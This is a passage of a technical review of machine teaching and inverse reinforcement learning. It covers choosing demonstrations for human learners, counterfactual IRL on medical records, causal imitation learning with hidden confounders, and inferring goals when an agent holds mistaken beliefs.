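Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the answer. Brown and Niekum apply it to IRL, where infinitely many reward functions produce the same policy. The learner can therefore use any reward weights from the class that makes the teacher's policy optimal, except weights that give every state the same reward. A learner who plans with them will do as well as the teacher under the teacher's own reward function. The teacher needs the smallest set of demonstrations that narrows the possible weights to the same class as showing its whole policy would.

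This is a form of the set cover problem, which means covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), first lists the half-spaces for the complete policy and removes any that the others already imply. It then runs the policy from each possible starting point and records which of the remaining half-spaces each run supplies. Finally, it repeatedly picks the run that supplies the most missing half-spaces until the list is complete.

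If the possible detours in the yard are 1, 2, 4 and 6 steps long and the robot's m is 3, the robot would take the two shorter detours and refuse the two longer ones. Taking the 2-step detour implies m ≥ 2, and therefore m ≥ 1. Refusing the 4-step detour implies m ≤ 4, and therefore m ≤ 6. SCOT would therefore show only the 2-step and 4-step cases.

Brown and Niekum prove that, with error-free demonstrations, picking the best run at each stage comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result, though it doesn't always produce the smallest set. The method also takes little computation, because the teacher only has to solve one full planning problem, for its own reward.

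An earlier method, by Cakmak and Lopes (2012), chose demonstrations to shrink the volume of the remaining region, which it estimated by sampling random points. Volume is hard to estimate when there are many features, and it is misleading when two actions are equally good. If the teacher demonstrates both, the two half-spaces overlap only on their shared boundary, which has no volume. The method then stops, even though the boundary may still contain many different reward functions.

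Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features. At its most thorough setting, the volume method took nearly three hours to choose 8.5 single-step demonstrations on average, and a learner taught with them chose the wrong action in 19% of states. SCOT took about a second to choose 17 demonstrations, and the learner chose the wrong action in 0.7% of states.

They also used SCOT as a benchmark for learners that choose where to ask for demonstrations. On 100 random grids, a learner that asked wherever its current policy risked the largest loss came close to SCOT's results. A learner that asked wherever it was least sure of the right action ended up no better than one that asked at random.

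A learner can infer more from a demonstration if they know that someone chose it in order to teach. Suppose the learner sees a single 2-step detour. If the robot was just doing its work, this shows only that m is at least 2. But if the robot was teaching and could have shown a detour of any length, a robot with m = 9 would have shown an 8-step detour, so the learner can infer that m is probably not far above 2.

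Brown and Niekum built this reasoning into a version of Bayesian IRL. For each candidate reward function, the method works out what a good teacher with that reward would have shown. It then lowers the candidate's probability if the real demonstrations were much more or less informative than this counterfactual lesson. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. A learner that mistakes ordinary work for a lesson will conclude too much, so the method includes a setting for how confident the learner is that it is being taught.

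### People are not exact learners

SCOT assumes a learner that draws every valid conclusion from what it sees. Huang and colleagues doubted that people do this. When they assumed an exact learner, their algorithm chose a single clip of the car, because every other candidate reward function would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. A person may not notice such small differences, though a machine can use them to eliminate candidates.

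Huang and colleagues therefore modelled less exact observers. One kind drops a candidate reward function only if its best path differs enough from the path on the screen. The other kind keeps every candidate but trusts it less the further the two paths diverge. They measured the difference between paths by reward, by the distance between the car's positions, and by whether both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front. Combining the second kind of observer with the reward measure gives the maximum-entropy formula again, although the noise is now in the observer's judgement rather than in the driving.

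Huang and colleagues tested the models on 191 people recruited online, of whom 161 passed an attention check. Each person watched the clips that one model had chosen, then picked which of four paths best matched the car's style in each of six new situations. The best model dropped candidates outright and compared positions. People who had learnt from its clips did better than people who had seen the exact learner's single clip (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40). This result somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked it as the best of five after seeing the scores. People who had learnt from its clips also did not do significantly better than people who had seen eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

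Part of the problem was that people overgeneralised. Those who saw the car use only one of two opposite strategies in a type of situation tended to think that it always used that one. They did worse on tests of the other strategy than people who had seen no examples of that type of situation. Similarly, someone who watched the robot in the yard go round the mud every day might conclude that it would never drive through.

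When Huang and colleagues made sure that every strategy appeared at least once, the model's clips did beat the random ones, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Random clips that also covered every strategy did not significantly beat the original random set (p = 0.159), so the model may have contributed something beyond variety.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested SCOT's choices on people in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the first of two experiments, 54 people in three groups of 18 watched demonstrations and then predicted the robot's path in new grids. One group watched SCOT's demonstrations, and the other two watched less informative ones. SCOT's group got 61% right, and the others got 65% and 67%. With groups this small, those gaps could easily be chance, but there was no sign of the advantage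 an exact learner would have had. People also rated SCOT's demonstrations the least informative.

In Lee and colleagues' second experiment, with 108 people, arranging demonstrations from easy to hard also had no overall effect. Keeping successive scenes similar and free of clutter did raise scores on hard tests, from 31% to 45%.

The area on the sphere was more useful for setting tests than for choosing lessons. A large area means that many different weights lead to the right prediction, so a person needs only a rough idea of the weights to answer correctly. Across both experiments, people answered 89% of the large-area tests correctly, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the small ones.

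Lee and colleagues attributed the failure of their lessons partly to their measure of information. The measure did not account for what the learner already knew, so it rated a demonstration as equally informative the second time. It also compared the robot's path with alternatives that a person might never think of.

### The alternatives a person would think of

Standard IRL generates alternatives by changing one action at each step of the path and then having the robot follow its usual policy. This is enough for a complete policy, because if no single change in any state would improve it, no combination of changes would either. But one demonstration visits only some of the states, and a route that matters for the comparison may differ from it by several changes.

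Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) note in *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the number of alternatives to check grows exponentially with the number of changes. By their formula, a 10-step path with six possible actions has 60 one-action deviations and 12,960 four-action ones, many of which add nothing new.

Lee and colleagues explain the problem with a case much like the robot's Monday and Tuesday. For the robot, mud is three times as bad as a step, and it first takes a 2-step detour round a patch. A person watching learns that mud is bad, but not how bad. Next, two patches make the detour 4 steps long, and the robot drives straight through. The person would naturally compare this with going all the way round again, but neither of the one-action alternatives they illustrate goes all the way round. One of them avoids the mud at first and drives through it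 later, which would not make sense under any weights in this task.

Because of the mismatch, standard IRL overestimates the value of a demonstration when it counts comparisons the person never makes, and underestimates that value when it leaves out the comparison they do make.

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals*, Lee and colleagues instead predict what the learner expects to see. Their method keeps track of a region of the sphere that stands for the reward weights the learner still considers possible. It draws a sample of weights from this region and, for each one, plans the path that a robot with those weights would take. A learner who had those weights in mind would expect that path. Comparing it with the robot's real path gives one inequality,

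w · (μ(real path) − μ(expected path)) ≥ 0,

where each μ now adds up the features over a whole route from its first state. The robot's true weights must rate the real route at least as highly as the expected one.

The method repeats this comparison for every demonstration the robot could give and every sampled set of weights. The robot then gives the demonstration that would rule out the largest part of the region. The method shrinks the region, draws a new sample and chooses again, until no demonstration would teach the learner anything more.

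Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, so that m is the only unknown, and a learner who has seen one 2-step detour thinks m could be anywhere from 2 to 10, all equally likely. The learner expects the robot to take a 4-step detour if m is above 4. Since 6 of the 8 units in the range lie above 4, they give the detour a probability of 75%. But the robot's m is 3, so it drives through. The learner then rules out every value above 4, which narrows the range from 8 units to 2.

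| Detour on offer | Learner's probability that the robot goes round | What the robot does | Range of m afterwards | Width before ÷ width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 100% | goes round | 2 to 10 | 1 |
| 4 steps | 75% | drives through | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 50% | drives through | 2 to 6 | 2 |
| 8 steps | 25% | drives through | 2 to 8 | 1.3 |

The method would choose the 4-step case, where the robot does what the learner least expects. In this simplified version, a more surprising choice always gives the learner more information, because the share of the range that remains possible equals the probability the learner had given to that choice.

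The 75% figure treats all values of m as equally likely at the start, whereas Lee and colleagues spread the learner's initial belief evenly over the sphere. On their assumption, someone who had seen Monday's detour would give the 4-step detour a probability of only about 53%. The demonstrations in the table would keep the same order, but the crossing would be much less surprising. Both are assumptions about what people initially believe, which Lee and colleagues did not measure.

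They used the same idea to predict how hard a test would be, by estimating how much of the learner's remaining region leads to the right answer. For the learner in the table, the 4-step case would be both the best lesson and the hardest question, because only 25% of the learner's range gives the correct prediction.

Lee and colleagues also tried introducing the features gradually, a technique they call feature scaffolding. In their delivery task, the robot gains reward for recharging its battery and loses reward for moving through mud and for each step it takes. Early demonstrations involve only two of these features, and later ones involve trade-offs among all three.

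### What the user study found

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and analysed the results of 212, after removing four whose scores were far below the rest. Everyone learnt three grid tasks. The first was the delivery task, the second had two kinds of tile with different penalties, and the third had a skateboard and a path that each reduced the penalty for a step. Abstract shapes replaced the objects so that nobody could guess from experience that mud was bad.

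The participants knew which features mattered, but had to infer the weights from five to seven demonstrations per task. They then predicted the robot's best path in six new grids for each task, two easy, two medium and two hard. About half the participants saw demonstrations chosen by the counterfactual method, and the rest saw ones chosen by the 2021 method, which uses one-action alternatives. In theory everyone received the same total information, because every set of demonstrations for a task left the same final area on the sphere.

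The difficulty measure matched people's performance well. They got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and they were less confident on the harder ones.

The counterfactual method did better on hard tests (44% correct against 37%, p = 0.048) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%, p = 0.002). Across all tests, the difference was not significant (p = 0.49). People taught by the counterfactual method also reported more mental effort, replayed the demonstrations slightly more often and took longer over the tests.

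Splitting the participants by whether they met the features gradually shows where the loss on easy tests came from.

| Alternatives used to choose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct | All tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action deviations | no | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action deviations | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Learner's expectations | no | 75% | 42% | 63% |
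| Learner's expectations | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The full method (last row) did as well as any other on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones, but its overall lead is too small to be significant. Its participants also reported the most mental effort. The poor average on easy tests comes entirely from the group in the third row.

Lee and colleagues suggest that their method moved too fast. It always searched for highly informative demonstrations, and people may have been unable to take in the first few because these differed too much from what they expected. The table fits this explanation fairly well, since the group that struggled had to deal with all the features at once. But for two of the three tasks, Lee and colleagues gave that group demonstrations with only 70% of the greatest possible gain, to keep the number of demonstrations equal across groups, and this should have slowed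 the pace, if anything.

In the doctoral thesis *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) offers another possibility. The information needed for easy tests seemed to come early in the sequence, and the information needed for hard tests came late. People may have remembered the last few demonstrations best and copied them.

When the thesis analyses each task separately, the reversal between easy and hard tests is significant only in the skateboard task, where the counterfactual method scored 49% against 27% on hard tests and 59% against 77% on easy ones. The difference in reported effort was significant only in the tile task. The two effects appeared in different tasks, so it is hard to argue that people did better on hard tests because they tried harder.

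### Testing the learner along the way

A fixed sequence of demonstrations can't slow down when a learner gets confused. Lee (2024) argues in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* that a lesson should differ from the learner's expectation "just enough to be meaningfully informative". So the robot has to find out what the learner currently expects.

The closed-loop system in Lee's thesis does this with tests. It divides the reward weights into small lessons, for example that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps and smaller than the penalty for four. After each lesson it sets one or more tests. If the person gets one wrong, the system shows the correct path, gives a simpler demonstration of the point they missed, and sets another test. If they fail again, it keeps testing and correcting them until they get one right.

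This requires a model of the learner that better tolerates contradictions. A wrong answer can contradict something the system had inferred the person had learnt, and two half-spaces that face in opposite directions have no region in common. The system therefore uses a particle filter, which is a set of candidate weights, each with a probability. Candidates on the wrong side of a new boundary lose probability, and those further from it lose more. If an answer contradicts almost all the candidates, the system spreads new ones over the side that the answer supports.

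Lee recruited 206 people to test the system on the delivery and skateboard tasks, and analysed the results of 204 in three equal groups. The first group saw a fixed sequence of demonstrations. The second also took tests and saw the correct answers, and the third used the full system, with extra demonstrations and repeat tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for every group.

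Lee scored the final predictions by regret, meaning the reward that the predicted path would lose compared with the robot's best path. Average regret was 0.42 for the fixed sequence and 0.24 for the full system, which is 43% lower (p = 0.027). The group that got tests and answers but no extra help averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

When Lee simply marked the predictions right or wrong, the groups did not differ significantly. People who used the full system made less serious mistakes, but not clearly fewer. Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In the delivery task it fell only from 0.21 to 0.16.

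The experiment is also weak evidence for counterfactual teaching itself. The fixed sequence already used the counterfactual method to choose its demonstrations, so the improvement must come from the tests, the feedback and the extra help. Some of it may come from practice, since people using the full system had spent part of their lesson predicting paths, the same task as in the final tests.

Lee also tried telling people the weights directly. A group of 68 people saw the numbers and a bar chart, but no demonstrations. Their average regret was 0.66, compared with 0.24 for people who used the full system and 0.22 for people who got both the system and the numbers. Yet the people who had only the numbers rated their own understanding at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for people who used the full system without the numbers. Lee asked for each rating before the tests on that task, so people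 rated their understanding of the first task before finding out how hard it is to turn a list of weights into a route.

Conversely, many people who could not say correctly whether each feature was good or bad for the robot presumably still had some idea of where it would go. In the experiment with the three groups, Lee asked people to guess each task's weights after they had finished its tests. Of the 68 who had used the full system, only 40 got the signs of the weights right for the delivery task and 37 for the skateboard task.

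Lee takes this as a sign that people probably don't carry out IRL in the way the teaching methods assume. Some may instead imitate the robot, remembering what it did in similar places without working out why. In the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, two coders classified 47 comments from participants. They found 25 and 27 comments that resembled reasoning about rewards, and 7 and 9 that resembled imitation, with the rest unclear. The tutorial may have contributed to the majority for reasoning about rewards, because it had told all participants that the robot's score depended on particular features.

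### Weights without beliefs

Lee and colleagues (2022) say in their abstract that people infer one another's beliefs and desires from behaviour, and that robots can therefore convey their own through demonstrations. But the method teaches only the robot's desires, in the form of reward weights. It models the person's beliefs about those weights and has no separate term for the robot's beliefs about the world.

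Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the person knows the whole MDP except the weights. The person therefore knows the map, what each action does, how heavily the robot discounts the future and which features matter to it. This is reasonable for a small grid on a screen, where the person can see everything and the robot makes no mistakes.

The assumption that a learner only has to infer the robot's weights is less reasonable for the people the method is meant to help. Lee and colleagues begin with an engineer who asks whether a delivery robot understands the terrain well enough to balance efficiency and safety. The answer depends partly on the robot's beliefs, since a robot with sensible weights can still fail to recognise mud. If the robot's map is out of date and it goes round a muddy patch that dried up last week, a learner who can adjust only their estimate of the weights has to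 conclude that the robot doesn't mind the extra steps.

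## How can the likely outcomes of untaken actions explain an expert's priorities?

On the small grids that Lee and colleagues used, anyone can work out how another route would have turned out for the robot. When a doctor chooses a treatment, however, the observer has to estimate from patient records what would have happened under a different one.

Statisticians call the results that would follow from each available action potential outcomes. Only the outcome of the chosen action happens, and the others are counterfactual. *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) introduces an IRL method based on potential outcomes, called counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning. The method uses a fixed set of records, because nobody can try out treatments on patients just to learn what their doctor cares about.

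### Priorities as weights on outcomes

The reward in this method is a weighted sum of the predicted results of an action. With two results, tumour volume and side effects, it is

R(h, a) = w₁ E[U(a) | h] + w₂ E[Z(a) | h],

where h is the patient's history so far, including earlier treatments, U(a) is the tumour volume that would follow action a, and Z(a) is the level of side effects. A doctor who wants less of both has two negative weights, and their relative size shows how aggressively the doctor treats.

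Suppose a patient is predicted to have a 20 cm³ tumour and 6 points of side effects with a drug, or a 25 cm³ tumour and 3 points without it. Looking one step ahead, a doctor with weights of −0.7 on tumour volume and −0.3 on side effects scores the drug at −15.8 and no drug at −18.4, and so prescribes it. With the weights swapped, the scores are −10.2 and −9.6, so the doctor doesn't prescribe it. A prescription therefore implies that avoiding 5 cm³ of tumour matters at least as much to this doctor as avoiding 3 points of side effects. Decisions about other patients, with different predicted outcomes, further narrow the range of possible ratios between the weights.

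### Why the doctor's own choices distort the estimates

Comparing patients who got a drug with patients who didn't is a poor way to predict the drug's effect when doctors treat sicker patients more often. Suppose a drug always shrinks tumours by 5 cm³, and doctors give it mostly to patients with large tumours.

| Patients | Number treated | Volume if treated | Volume if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
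| 100 with large tumours | 80 | 25 cm³ | 30 cm³ |
| 100 with small tumours | 20 | 5 cm³ | 10 cm³ |

The treated patients' tumours end up averaging 21 cm³ and the untreated patients' tumours 14 cm³, so the drug seems to add 7 cm³. Tumour size before treatment is a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the result.

One correction, inverse probability weighting, weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. A treated patient with a small tumour had a 20% chance of treatment and counts five times, while one with a large tumour had an 80% chance and counts 1.25 times. The weighted averages are 15 cm³ for the treated and 20 cm³ for the untreated, and the difference of 5 cm³ is the true effect.

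When treatment lasts several months, the first dose changes the tumour size that the doctor looks at before deciding on the second, a problem called time-dependent confounding. For example, suppose 100 patients all have 20 cm³ tumours and take the drug for a month. Half of the tumours shrink to 10 cm³ and half stay the same. The doctor then stops treating 40 of the 50 patients who responded but only 10 of the others, and each untreated tumour grows by 5 cm³. The average tumour among the patients who stopped is then 17 cm³, but it would have been 20 cm³ if everyone had stopped. The records make stopping look safer than it is because doctors mostly stopped treatment when the tumour had shrunk.

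*IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) uses a remedy called G-computation. It predicts the second month's result separately for each tumour size after the first month, then averages these predictions over the sizes expected if every patient received the first month's treatment. In the example, this gives (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 cm³.

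Bica and colleagues instead used the Counterfactual Recurrent Network, introduced in *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (2020). The network compresses a patient's history into a summary and is trained to make the treatment hard for a second network to predict from that summary. This makes the summaries of treated and untreated patients similar. A third network then predicts outcomes from the summary.

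Later work has criticised this balancing step. Hess and colleagues argue that it does not properly correct for time-dependent confounding, so predictions several steps ahead stay wrong however much data there is. It may even introduce bias. In the table, for example, a summary that hides who got the drug would also have to hide some of the information about tumour size, which the prediction needs. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, switched the step off. On simulated tumours, this made little difference when treatment depended weakly on the patient's condition. When it depended strongly, which is the case balancing is meant for, the versions without balancing did better in most tests and gave steadier results. Balancing did not help on partly simulated intensive-care data either.

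The correction may matter less than it seems for a single step. Bica and colleagues note that, under their assumptions, the expected outcome of a treatment equals the average outcome among patients with the same history who received it. An ordinary predictor that uses the patient's whole history would therefore estimate one-step effects correctly, given enough data. With limited data, it is least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely give to patients with similar histories.

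If doctors never give a treatment to a certain kind of patient, no method can estimate its effect on those patients from the records alone. When every patient with a 40° fever gets antibiotics, the network still predicts what would happen without them, but it extrapolates from milder cases. Bica and colleagues assume that every action has some chance of being taken at every step. They could guarantee this for their simulated doctor, who chose partly at random, but it may not hold in a hospital with firm rules. Treatments that are possible but unlikely also cause problems for inverse weighting, because a patient who received a treatment with a 10% chance five times in a row would count 100,000 times.

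### Judging policies that nobody followed

The predicted outcomes are also used to estimate feature totals for policies that no doctor followed, such as stopping antibiotics after two days. Bica and colleagues need these estimates because they build on Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which tries to match the expert's feature totals. The expert's totals come from averaging over the records, but nobody can run the other policies on real patients to measure theirs.

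The method lets the outcome predictor stand in for the patient. It learns the totals μ from the rule

μ(h, a) = φ(h, a) + γ μ(h′, a′),

where φ(h, a) lists the predicted outcomes of action a, h′ is the history with that action and its predicted outcomes added, and a′ is what the candidate policy would do next. An earlier method for fixed records could judge a candidate well only if it already resembled the expert. This one can start from random weights.

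The criticism from Hess and colleagues does not fully apply to this method, because it predicts one step at a time. But the method adds only the *average* predicted outcome to the history, which is a related weakness. Suppose antibiotics bring half the patients down to 37° and leave the other half at 39°. The average is 38°, so a policy of stopping treatment below 38.5° would appear to stop it for everyone, when it would actually stop it for half.

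### Tests on simulated and real doctors

Nobody knows a real doctor's true weights, so Bica and colleagues first simulated a doctor. They generated 10,000 patient trajectories, each up to 20 steps long, in which treatment shrank the tumour and worsened side effects. In one setting, the doctor's weights were −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, their method's estimates came closest to these weights. Another method, which used an ordinary network to predict the next step, also got the trade-off right, but its estimates varied much more. A version that ignored the patient's history did not recover the weights.

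The second test used the records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. The table compares how often each method's policy chose the same action as the doctor. The simulated doctor's results come from the −0.3 and −0.7 setting.

| Method | Simulated doctor's actions matched | Total reward in simulation | Real doctors' actions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, current measurements only | 62.5% | −3.78 | 70.1% |
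| Ordinary predictor, full history | 77.8% | −3.23 | 77.5% |
| Deep successor features, full history | 76.3% | −3.31 | 75.3% |
| Counterfactual IRL | 81.8% | −2.89 | 83.4% |

The simulated doctor earned −2.72. In both tests, using the history accounts for more of the improvement over the weakest method than the counterfactual predictor does. The predictor adds 4 points in simulation and 6 in intensive care. These gains are hard to attribute to balancing, because Bica and colleagues compared two differently built networks and did not test their own without the balancing step.

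The simulation also favoured the method, because the doctor's reward was a weighted sum of the next outcomes, the records were complete, and the doctor had learnt the drug's effects by practising in the same simulator.

For the real doctors, the largest weights were on temperature and white-cell count, the standard signs of a possible infection. Bica and colleagues point out that this agrees with medical guidelines. This is somewhat reassuring, but a doctor presumably wants to cure the infection and watches the fever as a sign of it. If we took the weight on temperature literally, we would expect the doctor to be fairly satisfied with paracetamol, which lowers a fever but doesn't kill the bacteria.

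A linear reward fits poorly here too, because it gives a fall from 37° to 35° the same value as one from 40° to 38°. Bica and colleagues suggest that medical knowledge could supply a more suitable function of the outcomes, as long as people can still interpret it. They also keep the weights fixed over time, so the method cannot represent a doctor whose priorities change.

### When the doctor is wrong about the drug

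The method predicts what a treatment really does. The doctor chose it because of what they *thought* it would do. Suppose a doctor cares equally about 1 cm³ of tumour and 1 point of side effects, and believes that a drug shrinks tumours by 6 cm³ when it really shrinks them by 3. The doctor prescribes it to everyone whose expected side effects are below 6 points. An observer who uses the true figure sees the doctor accept up to 6 points for 3 cm³, and concludes that each cubic centimetre matters twice as much as a point. In a one-step choice like this,

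inferred weight = true weight × believed effect ÷ true effect.

The mistake about the drug has led to a mistake about the doctor's values. If the drug had no effect, no weight on tumour volume could explain the prescriptions, and the observer would have to call them errors or find another motive.

Doctors misjudge the effects of treatments. *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, a survey of clinicians in primary care, found that they significantly overestimated the chance that common therapies would help a patient. Those with the largest overestimates were also likely to prescribe the treatments, which an observer could easily misread as a stronger desire for the benefit. *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, a survey of British family doctors, found that they overestimated harms as well as benefits.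 This would distort the inference less, because if a doctor doubles both, the errors cancel in the ratio between the weights. But the same survey cites an earlier review in which clinicians tended to overestimate benefits and underestimate harms, and those errors compound.

Bica and colleagues reply that they aim only to describe how the expert is "effectively behaving", and do not assume that doctors calculate counterfactuals or use a linear formula. This defence is reasonable for some purposes. For example, a health authority that wants to know which hospitals treat more aggressively can compare the weights without asking why they differ. But such a description is less helpful to anyone who wants to change or predict the behaviour. If a trial publishes the true figure of 3 cm³, the misinformed doctor will stop treating patients who expect between 3 and 6 points of side effects, while a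 well-informed doctor who really cares twice as much about tumours will continue to treat them.

Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, criticise the method for treating true and perceived effects as the same. Their alternative estimates the effects that a decision-maker seems to perceive, and lets these change with experience. They tested it on decisions to accept or refuse donor livers. It scored 0.824 at predicting the decisions, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. An adapted version of the method by Bica and colleagues scored 0.553.

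The comparison is harder on the adapted version than it looks, because that version assumed that clinicians accept a liver whenever this increases the patient's estimated survival, and so had no trade-off between outcomes to learn. A simple linear imitator that did not model beliefs scored 0.798. Chan and colleagues also replace one assumption with its reverse. They assume that clinicians want the best outcome and explain every choice by its perceived effects, so a real difference in values would show up as a difference in beliefs. They say that they offer only one plausible explanation of the behaviour.

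### When the expert sees more than the observer

The analysis so far also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. But doctors notice things that nobody writes down, such as a patient's colour or how the patient got out of a chair. If tumour size were missing from the earlier table, no reweighting could recover the drug's effect. The drug would seem to add 7 cm³, and the doctors would appear to want tumours to grow.

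Missing information can also make sensible doctors look inconsistent. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

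Research on causal imitation learning has studied hidden confounders closely, but mostly to copy experts rather than explain them. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (2020) gives the simple example of a driver who responds to the indicator light of the car in front, but the learner's sensors miss the light. The driver's braking and accelerating therefore looks random in the learner's data, so the learner brakes and accelerates at random and crashes.

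Whether a learner can overcome such a gap depends on how the variables are connected. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) provides a complete test for single decisions, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Both start from a causal diagram, which shows how the variables influence each other. The test checks whether the learner can remove any misleading link between action and reward by accounting for some set of observed variables.

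Sometimes this means ignoring information. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated an ant-like robot navigating a windy maze. The expert knows which way it is facing, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, partly because the wind affects both. A learner that relies on the compass steers into walls when the wind changes. In the causal diagram, the compass influences nothing else, so the causal methods leave it out.

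In the medium-sized maze, the expert succeeded 88% of the time, the two new causal methods 91% and 84%, and all four ordinary methods 0%. With a simulated humanoid in a larger maze, even the expert succeeded only 7% of the time, and the differences were too small to mean much. The ordinary methods did about as well as the causal ones until the wind changed. A method could therefore match an expert's actions on records from the same hospital, as in the antibiotics test, and still fail when conditions change.

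Earlier causal methods handled long tasks poorly, partly because the number of variables to consider grew with every step. Tagor and colleagues proved that a short window of recent steps is enough if hidden influences fade within a known time and the causal structure stays the same. Their method still requires knowing the causal diagram, and working that out for a ward full of doctors would be a serious research project.

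Inferring a reward can sometimes achieve more than copying. In a simulation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), causal imitation matched the expert's performance, while causal IRL exceeded it. However, the IRL method had an advantage because it also used knowledge about the form of the reward function.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what the expert sees and the learner doesn't from disturbances that neither sees. Their example is airline pricing. Staff know about seasonal demand that is missing from the data, and fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the staff when they set their margin, also move the final price. They write the recorded action as

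action = expert's intended action + hidden noise.

The noise also affects the situations the learner sees, so a learner that simply copies the expert confuses the noise with the expert's intentions. If noise from more than k steps ago no longer matters, the learner can use the history from before then as what economists call an instrument, because it is related to the present situation but not to the present noise. The learner looks for a policy whose errors average zero for every possible version of that older history.

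In a simulated version of the pricing task, this method came closest to the expert, while ordinary copying did little better than random. The advantage faded as the noise lasted longer. Shao and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much worse the learner can do than the expert. Part of that bound remains however well the learner is trained, because past events may not reveal everything the expert saw. They warn that the method does not suit every setting, especially healthcare, where hidden factors often do more than add noise to an action.

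Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to look nearly optimal. This question is more modest and needs no causal diagram. They first fit one reward function to all patients, then hold it fixed and let each patient's reward deviate from it, with a penalty that keeps the deviations small. The average size of the deviations measures how much information may be missing.

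In a cancer simulator, the measure rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as they hid more of what the simulated doctor could see. They also applied it to real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. With only the time recorded, the shared reward matched 55% of decisions and the measure was 13.7. Adding all 14 clinical variables raised the match to 63% and lowered the measure to 5.6, which suggests that even the full records leave out things the doctors used.

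Allowing the deviations raised the match to about 90% in both cases, but part of that increase comes from the method itself, which fits each patient's deviation to the same decisions it then explains. The measure also relies on the doctors' judgment. If some misread a chart or overrated a drug, the method would count their mistakes as missing information.

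## How can an observer infer goals when the agent may have the facts wrong?

The delivery robot's map shows that the way round the mud is 2 steps longer than the way through it. But someone has stacked pallets across a corner of the yard since the map was made, and the way round is now 4 steps longer. The robot's m is 3, which is more than the 2 extra steps on its map, so it sets off round the mud.

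The robot thought it was giving up only 2 steps, so its detour shows only that m is at least 2. An observer who sees the pallets and assumes the robot knows about them concludes instead that m is at least 4. If the observer then programs a second robot to accept every 4-step detour, that robot will waste a unit of effort on each one, judged by what the first robot wants.

Softmax choice does not remove the problem. Suppose the observer considers only m = 3 and m = 5, finds them equally likely and takes α = 1. A robot with a correct map would take a 4-step detour 27% of the time if m = 3 and 73% if m = 5. After seeing one detour, the observer is therefore 73% confident in the wrong value, m = 5.

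Now suppose the observer allows a 50% chance that the map is stale and shows a 2-step detour. There are four explanations to compare.

| m | Detour on the robot's map | Chance of going round | Observer's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 steps (correct) | 27% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2 steps (stale) | 73% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 4 steps (correct) | 73% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 2 steps (stale) | 95% | 35.5% |

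The two rows with m = 5 add up to 63%, so the observer still leans towards the wrong value, but less strongly. The two rows with a stale map also add up to 63%. The observer has therefore learnt something about the robot's beliefs as well, because taking such a long detour is some evidence that the robot didn't know how long it was. An observer who knew that the map was stale would put m = 5 at 57%, since both kinds of robot would probably accept a 2-step detour.

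The two middle rows are tied because in both the robot thinks the mud is one unit worse than the detour. They will stay tied however often the observer watches the robot make this choice with the same map. More generally, it is hard to tell mistakes from preferences by behaviour alone.

An observer can learn more by watching the robot discover its mistake. Suppose it reaches the corner, sees the pallets, turns back and drives through the mud. It now knows that the detour is 4 steps. If it ignores the effort already wasted, a robot with m = 3 would turn back 73% of the time, and one with m = 5 only 27% of the time. Seeing the robot turn back therefore raises the probability of the true explanation, m = 3 with a stale map, from 27% to 45%, making it the most likely of the four.

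### Bayesian theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to explain what people do by what they believe and want. In the classic test, the false-belief task, a child sees someone put an object in one place and leave, then sees another person move it. A child who understands false beliefs expects the first person to look for it where they left it.

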